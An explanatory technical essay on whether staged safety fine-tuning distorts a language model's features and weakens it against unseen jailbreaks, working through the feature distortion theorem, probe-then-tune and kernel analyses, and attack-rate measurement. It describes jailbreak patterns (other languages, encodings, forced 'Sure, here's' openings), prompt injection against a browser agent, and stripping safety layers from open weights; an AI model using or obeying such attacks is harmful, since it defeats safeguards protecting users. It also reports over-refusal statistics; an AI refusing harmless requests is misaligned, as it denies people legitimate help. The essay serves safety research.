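# Does staged safety fine-tuning distort a model's features and weaken it against new attacks?

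## How models are trained for safety in stages, and why the stages might matter

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers usually do it late, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge and skill, and it adjusts the same weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) that hold those abilities. Research on transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, suggests this order could cause problems. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified network that later training can change how the network represents the inputs it trains on but not how it represents other inputs, which makes it less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. If safety training has the same effect, a model could learn to refuse the harmful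 requests in its training data but remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The proof does not cover language models, so whether this happens in them would have to be tested by experiment.

### From raw text to a chat model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and skills. A pretrained model only continues text, so instruction tuning teaches it to treat its input as a request and carry it out, even when the request is harmful. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it which requests to decline.

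Real pipelines are less tidy. One of the best documented is that of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as well as the finished models. Pretraining runs for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" phase then adds 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and already includes some instruction data. The next 50 or 100 billion tokens include many long documents, so that the model can handle longer inputs. Post-training turns this base model into a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Each version goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

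Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage. Safety prompts are mixed with other prompts, making up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million in the Instruct model's supervised data (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 in its preference data (10%). The safety examples come after trillions of tokens of other training and are followed by a reinforcement learning stage whose data cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category.

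Other developers start earlier. For JT-Safe-V2, a Chinese model, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, attached notes on context, source and safety to the pretraining documents, put safety instructions into the supervised data, and used a stronger model as a judge during reinforcement learning to penalise unsafe answers. This is still unusual. Most production systems rely on training after pretraining for their safety, according to Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

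### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with target answers. Each step adjusts the weights to make the target answer more probable given the prompt. In safety data, the target is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones.

Preference optimization uses two answers to each prompt, a preferred one $y^p$ and a worse one $y^l$. The common version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximises the average of

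$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p_\theta(y^p|x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^p|x)\big]-\gamma\big[\log p_\theta(y^l|x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants, usually equal. The first bracket measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer above its starting level, and the second does the same for the worse answer. Training widens the gap between them. In the standard safety case, the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Olmo 3's developers built many of their pairs with less work. For the Think model, they took the preferred answer to every prompt from a large Qwen3 model and the worse one from a very small Qwen3 model. The preferred answer to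 a safety prompt is therefore whatever the larger model wrote, whether or not it refused.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule or a judge model rewards the better ones.

A developer can let any of these methods change all the weights or can restrict the change, usually with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072, under 1% as many, and they can change the layer in only 16 independent directions. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W$ permanently or keep it as a separate file.

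Kumar and colleagues restrict training differently. They write the network as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is every layer but the last and $B$ is the parameters of those layers. These layers turn an input $x$ into features, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. The head $v$ is the last linear layer, which turns features into an output; in a language model, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains the head and $B$ together. Since every input passes through the same head, a head that has adjusted to altered features may give wrong outputs for inputs whose features training left unchanged.

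### Patching after release

A jailbreak rewords or reframes a harmful request so that a safety-trained model complies with it. People keep finding new jailbreaks after a model is released, and developers respond with more training. A related problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will process. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser because its automated testing had found a new class of these attacks. The update included a model trained against them, and the company described a "rapid response loop" for finding and fixing the next ones. These rounds of patching have no planned end, because OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

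Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated a round of this kind. Their agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, hypothesises which kinds of query trigger it, and writes 20 harmful queries and 20 similar but harmless ones for each hypothesis. It then trains a LoRA on a mixture of these queries and ordinary post-training data, trying new mixtures and settings until the failure rate falls below 5% with little loss of general ability. Zhang and colleagues still advise developers to mix safety data into general post-training from the start. When they patched a finished Llama 3.1 model, the agent had to devote 85% of its training budget to ordinary data to stop the model from forgetting other skills.

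### What counts as a new attack

Kumar and colleagues call a test in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For example, labeling sketches is an out-of-distribution test for a classifier trained on photographs. An attacker searches for the input the model handles worst, whereas the sketches were not drawn to fool the classifier. Average performance on a fixed set of inputs may therefore be a poor guide to the worst case.

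For a linear network, the average squared error on test inputs equals the largest squared error that an attacker can cause with inputs of limited size. Let $w$ be the difference between the correct linear function and the learned one, and let $\Sigma$ describe how the test inputs spread out in each direction. Both errors are $w^\top \Sigma w$ when the attacker's inputs are limited to $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x \le 1$. This equality depends on the network being linear and the input size being limited, and neither condition holds for a language model facing an attacker who writes text.

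Jailbreaks can easily fall outside the safety training data. Jain and colleagues point out that safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, and generally in English. A model may understand a request in another language or an unusual encoding without having seen a similar safety example in training. Other jailbreaks combine a harmful request with a harmless instruction, such as to begin the reply with "Sure, here's".

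Experimenters approximate an attacker by leaving some kinds of attack out of safety training and then testing the model on them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set aside a tenth of their agent's hypotheses, chosen because they differed from the rest. But the same agent wrote both the training and test queries, so the test is easier than one written by someone else.

### Counting successful attacks

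The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is a harmful request, $\tau$ is the attack's rewriting of it, $L$ produces the model's response, and the judge $J$ (a person, a text-matching rule or another model) returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is safer.

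Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies often aren't comparable, because the studies use different requests, judges and rules for combining results. The rules for combining results can matter more than the other differences. If an attack works 5% of the time on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. Two studies of the same model would therefore report rates of 5% and 92% if one allowed a single try and the other allowed 50.

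In the Olmo 3 checkpoints, the training stage that appears to weaken safety depends on the test. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. That share fell from 39.0% for the 7-billion-weight base model to 3.0% after the Instruct version's supervised stage, rose after DPO, and fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues' safety score for the same Instruct version, on which higher is better, was 89.5 after the supervised stage, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. Safety therefore worsened after DPO on the first test and after reinforcement learning on the second. Comparisons within one study that hold everything but the training fixed are much more reliable.

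### Why a low rate can mislead

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible, but is useless. A milder form of this fault, called over-refusal, is common. An over-refusing model rejects harmless requests, typically ones that look risky. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

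Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless prompts even when every training label is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes that different examples would produce in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful examples produce very similar changes, which add up over training. These changes are more like those that would teach the model to refuse a harmless but risky-looking prompt than those that would teach it to help.

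*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). The table below shows results for four of these models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke over-refusal. The last row follows from the definitions.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
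|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| A model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% |

Judged by the right-hand column alone, Qwen and Llama look about equally good, and the useless model looks better than both. Any table of attack success rates also needs over-refusal rates, because a training method that lowers the first while raising the second may only have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general. Over-refusal rates also depend on the test set. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which counts partial refusals as well as full ones, reports consistently higher rates on safe prompts that contain alarming words than on ordinary user questions.

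### Four claims

The worry about staged safety training combines four claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. Safety fine-tuning distorts a language model's features.
2. That distortion weakens the model against new kinds of attack.
3. A different order of training, or a narrower scope of update, reduces the damage.
4. Safety in a separate module is easier to remove than safety trained into the weights.

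To test whether safety training distorts a model's features, a researcher can run the same inputs through the model before and after that training and compare the features. Any training that alters behaviour changes something inside the model, so a change alone doesn't show distortion. Distortion means that features move along directions present in the safety data but not along others. Jain and colleagues compared pretrained Llama models with their released chat versions, which differ by instruction tuning as well as safety training. They also trained small networks on an artificial language, where they could isolate the safety stage because they controlled exactly what the safety data contained.

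Distorted features might do no harm. Jailbreaks may succeed simply because the safety data had no examples like them, whether or not the features of other inputs changed along with those of the safety data. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to reduce distortion while keeping the safety data the same, then count how many held-out attacks succeed. The cleanest version of this test uses image classifiers, but it doesn't include an attacker who writes text.

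Finding out whether the order and scope of safety training matter requires training experiments. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights, adding safety data to pretraining either from the start or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training on harmless mathematics problems, and also measured over-refusal. Models that started later also saw less safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. An experiment on scope would use the same safety data for a full update and for a restricted one, such as a LoRA. A good result from either kind of experiment would be useful to developers even if distortion played no part in it.

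Removal tests provide evidence on the last claim. In these tests, someone with a stated level of access tries to disable the safety behaviour, and the experimenter records how much data and computation it takes. Feng and colleagues describe safety classifiers and guardrails as outer layers of control around a finished model. Latif and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the users of an open model will run them, and anyone who has the model's files can leave them out. Further fine-tuning can change the weights too, so experiments need to measure how much harder it is to remove safety behaviour trained into the weights than to omit an outer layer.

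## What the feature distortion theorem proves

Kumar and colleagues proved their theorem for a two-layer linear network, the simplest network that has both features and a head. If this network starts fine-tuning with an untrained head, it keeps making errors on unfamiliar inputs however long it trains, even if pretraining gave it perfect features. Training the head first prevents this. A chat model already has a trained head when its safety training begins, so whether the theorem applies to it depends on which steps of the proof require an untrained head.

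### The network and its data

The network computes

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The matrix $B$ turns it into $k$ features, and the head $v$ multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The right answers come from a network of the same form, with ideal features $B_\star$ and an ideal head $v_\star$. Their product, $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$, gives one weight for each input number. Pretraining supplies features $B_0$, which may differ slightly from the ideal ones.

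The training inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, span only a subspace $S$ of the input space. Kumar and colleagues give an example with 100 features and 10,000 input dimensions, of which the training data span about 5,000. Unfamiliar test inputs also vary along directions at right angles to $S$, which make up the subspace $S^\perp$.

Training uses gradient descent with vanishingly small steps to reduce the squared error $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, where $Y$ lists the target outputs. Linear probing changes only $v$, while fine-tuning also changes $B$.

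### Why some features never change

The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so $\nabla_B u = 0$ and no training step changes $Bu$. The features of $u$ stay as they were after pretraining, while the features of the training inputs change. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The output for $u$ can still change, because training also updates the head.

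This step of the proof requires only a linear first layer, because each update to that layer is then a combination of training inputs. It doesn't depend on the head's initialization or the quality of the features. The head does matter, however, to whether the frozen features do any harm.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the damage. The correct function adds the two inputs, so its weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has produced the right feature, (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction and has length 1. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1, so the second input is zero throughout training.

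Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and raises the head until the output for (1, 0) is 1. That takes a head of 1.414. Multiplying the head by the feature gives (1, 1), the correct function, so the network also gives the right output for (0, 1), which was not in its training data.

Fine-tuning can also reach the target by increasing the first feature weight, $b_1$. The output for the training input is $v b_1$, and gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

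$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,v$$

Multiplying the first rate by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same quantity, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow equally fast and $v^2 - b_1^2$ never changes. If the head starts at zero, this difference is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.13$ and $v \approx 0.88$. The head stopped short of 1.414 because the first feature weight also grew. The second feature weight stayed at 0.707 instead of growing to offset the smaller head, so the network learned the weights (1, 0.62).

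| Method | Starting head | Final head | Final feature weights | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | any | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | (1, 0.62) |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 1.25 | (0.80, 0.71) | (1, 0.89) |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 1.94 | (0.52, 0.71) | (1, 1.37) |

All four networks fit the training example perfectly. The closer the head starts to 1.414, the less the feature has to change and the smaller the error on the second input.

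### The lower bound

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 sets a minimum for the error on unfamiliar inputs:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

- $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the average squared error on off-distribution inputs.
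- $\Sigma$ describes how those inputs spread out, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their spread in the direction where they vary least.
- $R_0$ is the set of input directions to which the pretrained features respond. The cosine, between 0 and 1, measures how well $S^\perp$ covers them. It is zero if one of these directions lies entirely inside the training data.
- $\varphi$ measures the mismatch between the starting head $v_0$ and the ideal head. Its square is the absolute difference between $\|v_\star\|^4$ and $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2$.
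- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, meaning their distance from the ideal ones after the best rotation.

The proof assumes that fine-tuning has produced a network with almost no error and works backwards. Inputs in $S^\perp$ still have their pretrained features, so their outputs can be right only if the final head is close to $v_\star$. But the head can't move independently of the features. The matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ keeps its starting value throughout training, just as $v^2 - b_1^2$ did in the example. Multiplying it by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

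$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B^\top v_\star\|^2$$

If the final head is close to $v_\star$ and the network is accurate, then $B^\top v_\star$ is close to $w_\star$. If the pretrained features were good, $B_0^\top v_\star$ is also close to $w_\star$. The two subtracted terms then nearly cancel, leaving $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 \approx (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$. The network can therefore be accurate only if the starting head already had the right overlap with the ideal one. Otherwise, it must be wrong either on inputs like the training data or on inputs unlike them.

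In the worked example, with test inputs that vary equally in both directions, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.24 for a starting head of zero, and the actual error is 0.38. For a starting head of 1.2, the minimum is 0.10 and the actual error is 0.11.

The guarantee is much weaker in larger networks. With Kumar and colleagues' illustrative dimensions and randomly oriented training data, the cosine is about 0.6 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 10. If $w_\star$ has length 1 and the head starts at zero, the guaranteed minimum error is about 0.015, while a network that outputs zero for every input has an error of 1 on the same scale. The 0.015 figure is rough because the proof drops constant factors, and the minimum disappears once $\epsilon$ exceeds it. The theorem proves that the damage exists in this setting, but measuring its size in a real network requires experiments. In Kumar and colleagues' tests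 on image classifiers, fine-tuning was on average 7 percentage points less accurate than probing on unfamiliar images.

The $\epsilon$ term enters with a minus sign, so worse features weaken the guarantee, because the error in the pretrained features and the error from fine-tuning can cancel. Suppose pretraining had found the feature (0.6, 0.8) in the worked example. Probing then gives (1, 1.33), which overestimates the second weight. Fine-tuning from a zero head gives (1, 0.73), which underestimates it by less. Fine-tuning is more accurate here only because its error offsets the flaw in the feature. With the opposite flaw, (0.8, 0.6), probing gives (1, 0.75) and fine-tuning gives (1, 0.51), so both underestimate the second weight and fine-tuning does so by more.

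### Why stopping early does not help

Early stopping, which engineers often use to keep a model from fitting quirks of its training data at the expense of more general patterns, does not help here because the lower bound holds at every moment of training. The conserved quantity links the head to the features from the first step, and the network is never accurate during training.

In the worked example, stopping early increases the error. When the head has risen from 0 to 0.5, the network computes (0.43, 0.35), which is wrong on both inputs. Both weights then rise steadily towards (1, 0.62), so the error on the second input is smallest at the end.

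If the pretrained features are imperfect, probing may be unable to fit all the training data with any head, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the features to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning then has lower error than probing on inputs like the training data. They also proved that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of probing's error to fine-tuning's on unfamiliar inputs approaches zero.

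### What probing first achieves

Probe-then-tune, or LP-FT, is meant to get both advantages by training the head on the pretrained features and then fine-tuning the whole model from that head. Kumar and colleagues' Proposition 3.7 shows that, when the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random head has a positive error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, while fine-tuning from the probed head has none.

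The second half of this result is limited because, with perfect features, probing already finds the correct function. The training error and its gradient are then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues describe the proposition as a first result and acknowledge that probing alone would do just as well in this case. They could not prove any upper limit on the damage when the features have some error and fine-tuning does change the model. The theory gives a reason to expect probe-then-tune to help, because a well-aligned head removes the main term in the lower bound, but the evidence that it does help comes from experiments.

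### From two linear layers to a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has many layers and is far from linear. One way to analyse its training is to approximate the network by a straight line around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input. Training then depends on one quantity, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top \nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the kernel is near zero and training on one input barely affects the output for the other.

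Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used this tool to study probe-then-tune in classifiers with the form $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ computes the features and the matrix $V$ is the head. They split the kernel into two parts:

$$K(x,x_i) = \underbrace{\big(\phi_0(x)^\top\phi_0(x_i) + 1\big)I}_{\text{learning through the head}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_0\,J(x)\,J(x_i)^\top V_0^\top}_{\text{learning through the features}}$$

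Here $J(x)$ records how the features of $x$ respond to small changes in the weights below the head. Linear probing uses only the first part, and fine-tuning uses both. After one pass through the training data with learning rate $\eta$, the features of an input $x$ have changed by

$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i J(x)\,J(x_i)^\top V_0^\top \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label of training example $i$ and the probabilities that the model gave at the start.

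For a linear first layer, $J(x)J(x_i)^\top$ reduces to $x^\top x_i$ times the identity matrix, which is zero when $x$ is at right angles to every training input. Kumar and colleagues' frozen features therefore follow as a special case. In a transformer the product is rarely exactly zero, so an unfamiliar input's features usually move at least a little, but they move less if they depend on the weights differently from the training inputs' features.

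The formula also gives two reasons why probing first should reduce feature change. First, the model's predictions are already fairly accurate after probing, so the $\delta_i$ are small, which matches Kumar and colleagues' explanation. Tomihari and Sato added the second reason, which is the size of the head. $V_0$ appears once in the formula for feature change but twice in the feature part of the kernel, which governs the outputs. Doubling the head therefore doubles a training step's effect on the features and quadruples its effect on the outputs through the features. For a given change in the outputs, the features then need to move only about half as far.

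Probing makes the head much larger. Only the head can change during probing, and with the usual classification loss, a model that already ranks the right label first can reduce its loss further by scaling up the head, which makes its predictions more confident. Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, probing raised the size of the head from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features.

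A large head helps only if its predictions are reasonable. In the worked example, a starting head of 2 did more harm than one of 1.2 because it was too large for the task's numerical targets, and the feature had to shrink to compensate. In classification, enlarging a head that already picks the right labels doesn't create new errors to correct.

Probe-then-tune makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's predicted probability and its actual accuracy was 64 percentage points after probe-then-tune and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26. This correction would matter for a safety classifier, whose operator decides what to block by setting a threshold on its score.

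Tomihari and Sato also extended the analysis to low-rank adapters (LoRA). In a network with a linear first layer, LoRA leaves the head part of the kernel unchanged and multiplies the feature part by roughly a constant, which depends on the adapter's rank $r$ and its starting values. This implies that LoRA changes the features in much the same pattern as full fine-tuning, but by a different amount. The match is only approximate because one of the adapter's two matrices starts with random values and responds to every input direction, so LoRA also causes some change in features that full fine-tuning would leave alone. The stated probability that the approximation holds is at least $1 - 4\exp(-(\zeta^2-\zeta^3)r/4)$ for an error tolerance $\zeta$. Below rank 38 this expression is negative for every tolerance between 0 and 1, so the proposition gives no guarantee at common ranks such as 8 or 16.

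The measurements give better support than the proof. On another inference dataset, CB, the feature part of the kernel had a similar structure under LoRA and full fine-tuning. With LoRA, probing first reduced the average movement of the features on RTE from 10.6 to 4.6. All of these tests used classifiers, and the theory covers a single pass through the data.

### How nearly linear is fine-tuning?

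The kernel account is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation, which in the worked example fails where the damage is greatest. If the head starts at zero, a small change to the feature has no effect on the output, so the approximate network can learn only through its head. It behaves like linear probing and ends at (1, 1), whereas real fine-tuning ends at (1, 0.62). The approximation is accurate if the network starts near a solution. From a starting head of 1.2, for example, it gives 0.888 for the second weight, and real fine-tuning gives 0.887.

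*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar condition. It proves that fine-tuning a very wide language model follows the kernel account if the model can nearly solve the new task before fine-tuning. A suitable prompt can meet this condition by turning the task into one from pretraining. For example, the model can classify a film review by filling the blank in "It was [blank]" with "great" or "terrible", using its existing output layer. A randomly initialised head can't meet the condition, because its first predictions are wrong however good the features are.

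Malladi and colleagues then tested RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A classifier built from the kernel alone came close to real fine-tuning on 12 tasks, but the training itself was nearly linear on only eight. That standard was lenient, because the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. It proves a limit, which grows with training time, on how far the fine-tuned model can then differ from its straight-line approximation. Despite the title, its main experiments also used RoBERTa-base, with rank-8 adapters. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, a penalty of strength 10 meant that the weights moved 0.34 instead of 2.52, with almost no loss of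 accuracy. The gap between the model's outputs and the approximation fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, and penalties of strength 2 or less widened it. Keeping the weights close to their starting point therefore did little to make training linear on that dataset.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks the approximation on LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 64 times larger than RoBERTa-base and much more like a modern chat model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of the field's theory, cites Malladi and colleagues' results among the evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear. It also warns that linearised networks are unrealistic in important ways. Fully nonlinear networks can provably learn some tasks from fewer examples because they learn new features suited to the task, and the approximation leaves out this feature learning.

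None of these experiments trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and refusal may be a hard case for the theory. Malladi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model has nearly solved the task before fine-tuning. But an instruction-tuned model tends to comply with harmful requests, so it gives the desired refusals a low probability at the start of safety training. Later rounds of safety training fit the assumption better, because the model already refuses most harmful requests.

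### Which safety models get a new head?

The clearest source of damage in the theorem is a head that starts at zero or at random. Safety training of a chat model instead starts from the output layer trained in pretraining, whose vocabulary already includes the words of a refusal. If that layer is close to the ideal head for the new task, then $\varphi$ is small, and the theorem's lower bound on the damage is small or zero.

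However, a small $\varphi$ doesn't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the theorem sets only a minimum for the error. In an adapted version of the worked example, a positive output stands for compliance and a negative one for refusal. The network starts with a trained head of 1.414 and the feature (0.707, 0.707), so it computes (1, 1) and complies with both kinds of request. Safety training then uses one example, the input (1, 0) with target −1. The conserved quantity is now $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and fine-tuning ends with the head back at 1.414 and the first feature weight at −0.707. The network now computes (−1, 1), so it refuses the request it was trained on and complies with the other exactly as before.

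Linear probing would have reversed the head and produced (−1, −1), a refusal of both. Yet $\varphi$ is zero here, because its formula squares the overlap between the two heads, so a head that points exactly the wrong way counts as a perfect match. The example shows that a trained head can keep safety training from affecting unfamiliar requests. The frozen features are enough to cause this, and they don't depend on the starting head. The example is not a model of a chat system, because a real output layer scores thousands of tokens separately and doesn't need to change sign to produce a refusal.

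In a chat model, though, the features are not literally frozen. The theorem requires some input directions to be missing from the training data. A layer of a language model might receive 4,096 numbers for each token, and even a modest safety dataset contains many times more than 4,096 tokens, so the layer's inputs will normally span every direction to some extent. For future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest getting around this with the kernel account, which represents each input by its gradient. The gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so a training set can span only a small part of a space with billions of dimensions. They did not extend the proof to that setting.

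Reward models fit the theorem much better. A reward model scores a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), developers usually build one by attaching a randomly initialised head, which outputs a single score, to a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model. The paper cites the risk that this head will distort the features and make the scores less reliable on unfamiliar answers. To reduce that risk, it keeps the original output layer alongside the new head and trains both on the same features. The total loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times the reward loss plus $\alpha$ times a text-generation loss, which discourages changes that damage the model's ability to write. The theorem more directly supports a different remedy, training the reward head alone before training the rest of the model.

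A flawed reward model can also affect a chat model that never had a new head. Reinforcement learning trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the scores are wrong for unusual answers, the chat model may learn to give unsafe answers that the reward model scores as safe. DPO avoids this problem because it needs no separate reward model.

Some guard classifiers, which screen requests to another model or its answers, have a new head that outputs a probability of harm. The theorem's result about untrained heads applies directly to them. Others are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" through their existing output layer, so they resemble chat models in this respect.

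### When an attacker chooses the input

In a linear network, the average error equals the worst error an attacker can cause with inputs limited to $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x \le 1$, as Kumar and colleagues mention in a footnote. The theorem therefore seems to apply to attacks as well as to unfamiliar data, but only to attacks with very small inputs. For inputs drawn at random from the test distribution, $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ averages $d$, the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, the attacker's inputs have to be about 100 times shorter than ordinary ones. An attacker using inputs of ordinary size could cause a squared error $d$ times the average.

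The theorem guarantees an error in at least some directions outside the training data. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that a stronger version would show an error in every such direction, but they could not prove it. If only a few directions are bad, a random test input will mostly point elsewhere and the average error will look small. This would give attackers a further advantage, because they can search for the bad directions and use only those.

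In other respects the theorem may overstate the harm. It measures numerical error, while an attack on a chat model either succeeds or fails. In the worked example, fine-tuning from a zero head gives (0, 1) an output of 0.62 when the correct value is 1. A network that flagged every input scoring above 0.5 would still flag this one. Distortion causes a failure only when it moves an input across the threshold, but an attacker would look for requests already close to it.

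Text also has no obvious counterpart to the size limit, since no single measure of size applies to both translating a request and spreading it over several messages. Such changes also cast doubt on the assumption that the same features are useful for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A pretrained model may well represent a harmful request in French much as it represents the same request in English, in which case safety training has useful features to preserve. But if the request is in a cipher that the model can barely read, its pretrained features may not represent the harm at all, and then neither a better starting head nor a gentler update would stop the attack.

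## Probe-then-tune experiments on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theorem. Fine-tuned image classifiers did better than probed ones on familiar images and worse on unfamiliar ones, and probe-then-tune had the best average on both. Later studies found that probing first helps when the pretrained features already suit the new images, and that plain fine-tuning can do better when they don't. The choice of pretrained model matters even more for deliberately perturbed images, the closest image counterpart to a jailbreak.

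### Ten tests on unfamiliar images

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten sets of unfamiliar images. In Living-17, for example, the training photographs of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the unfamiliar ones show brown bears and polar bears. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they used a vision transformer from CLIP, a system that learned to match images with captions. The other classifiers were ResNet-50s, an older design, pretrained with CLIP or with versions of MoCo, which learns from unlabelled images. Fine-tuning started from an untrained head, as in the theorem. Kumar and colleagues chose the training settings using only familiar images.

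The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the six shifts outside ImageNet, followed by the overall averages.

| Training images | Test images | Fine-tuning | Probing | Probe-then-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
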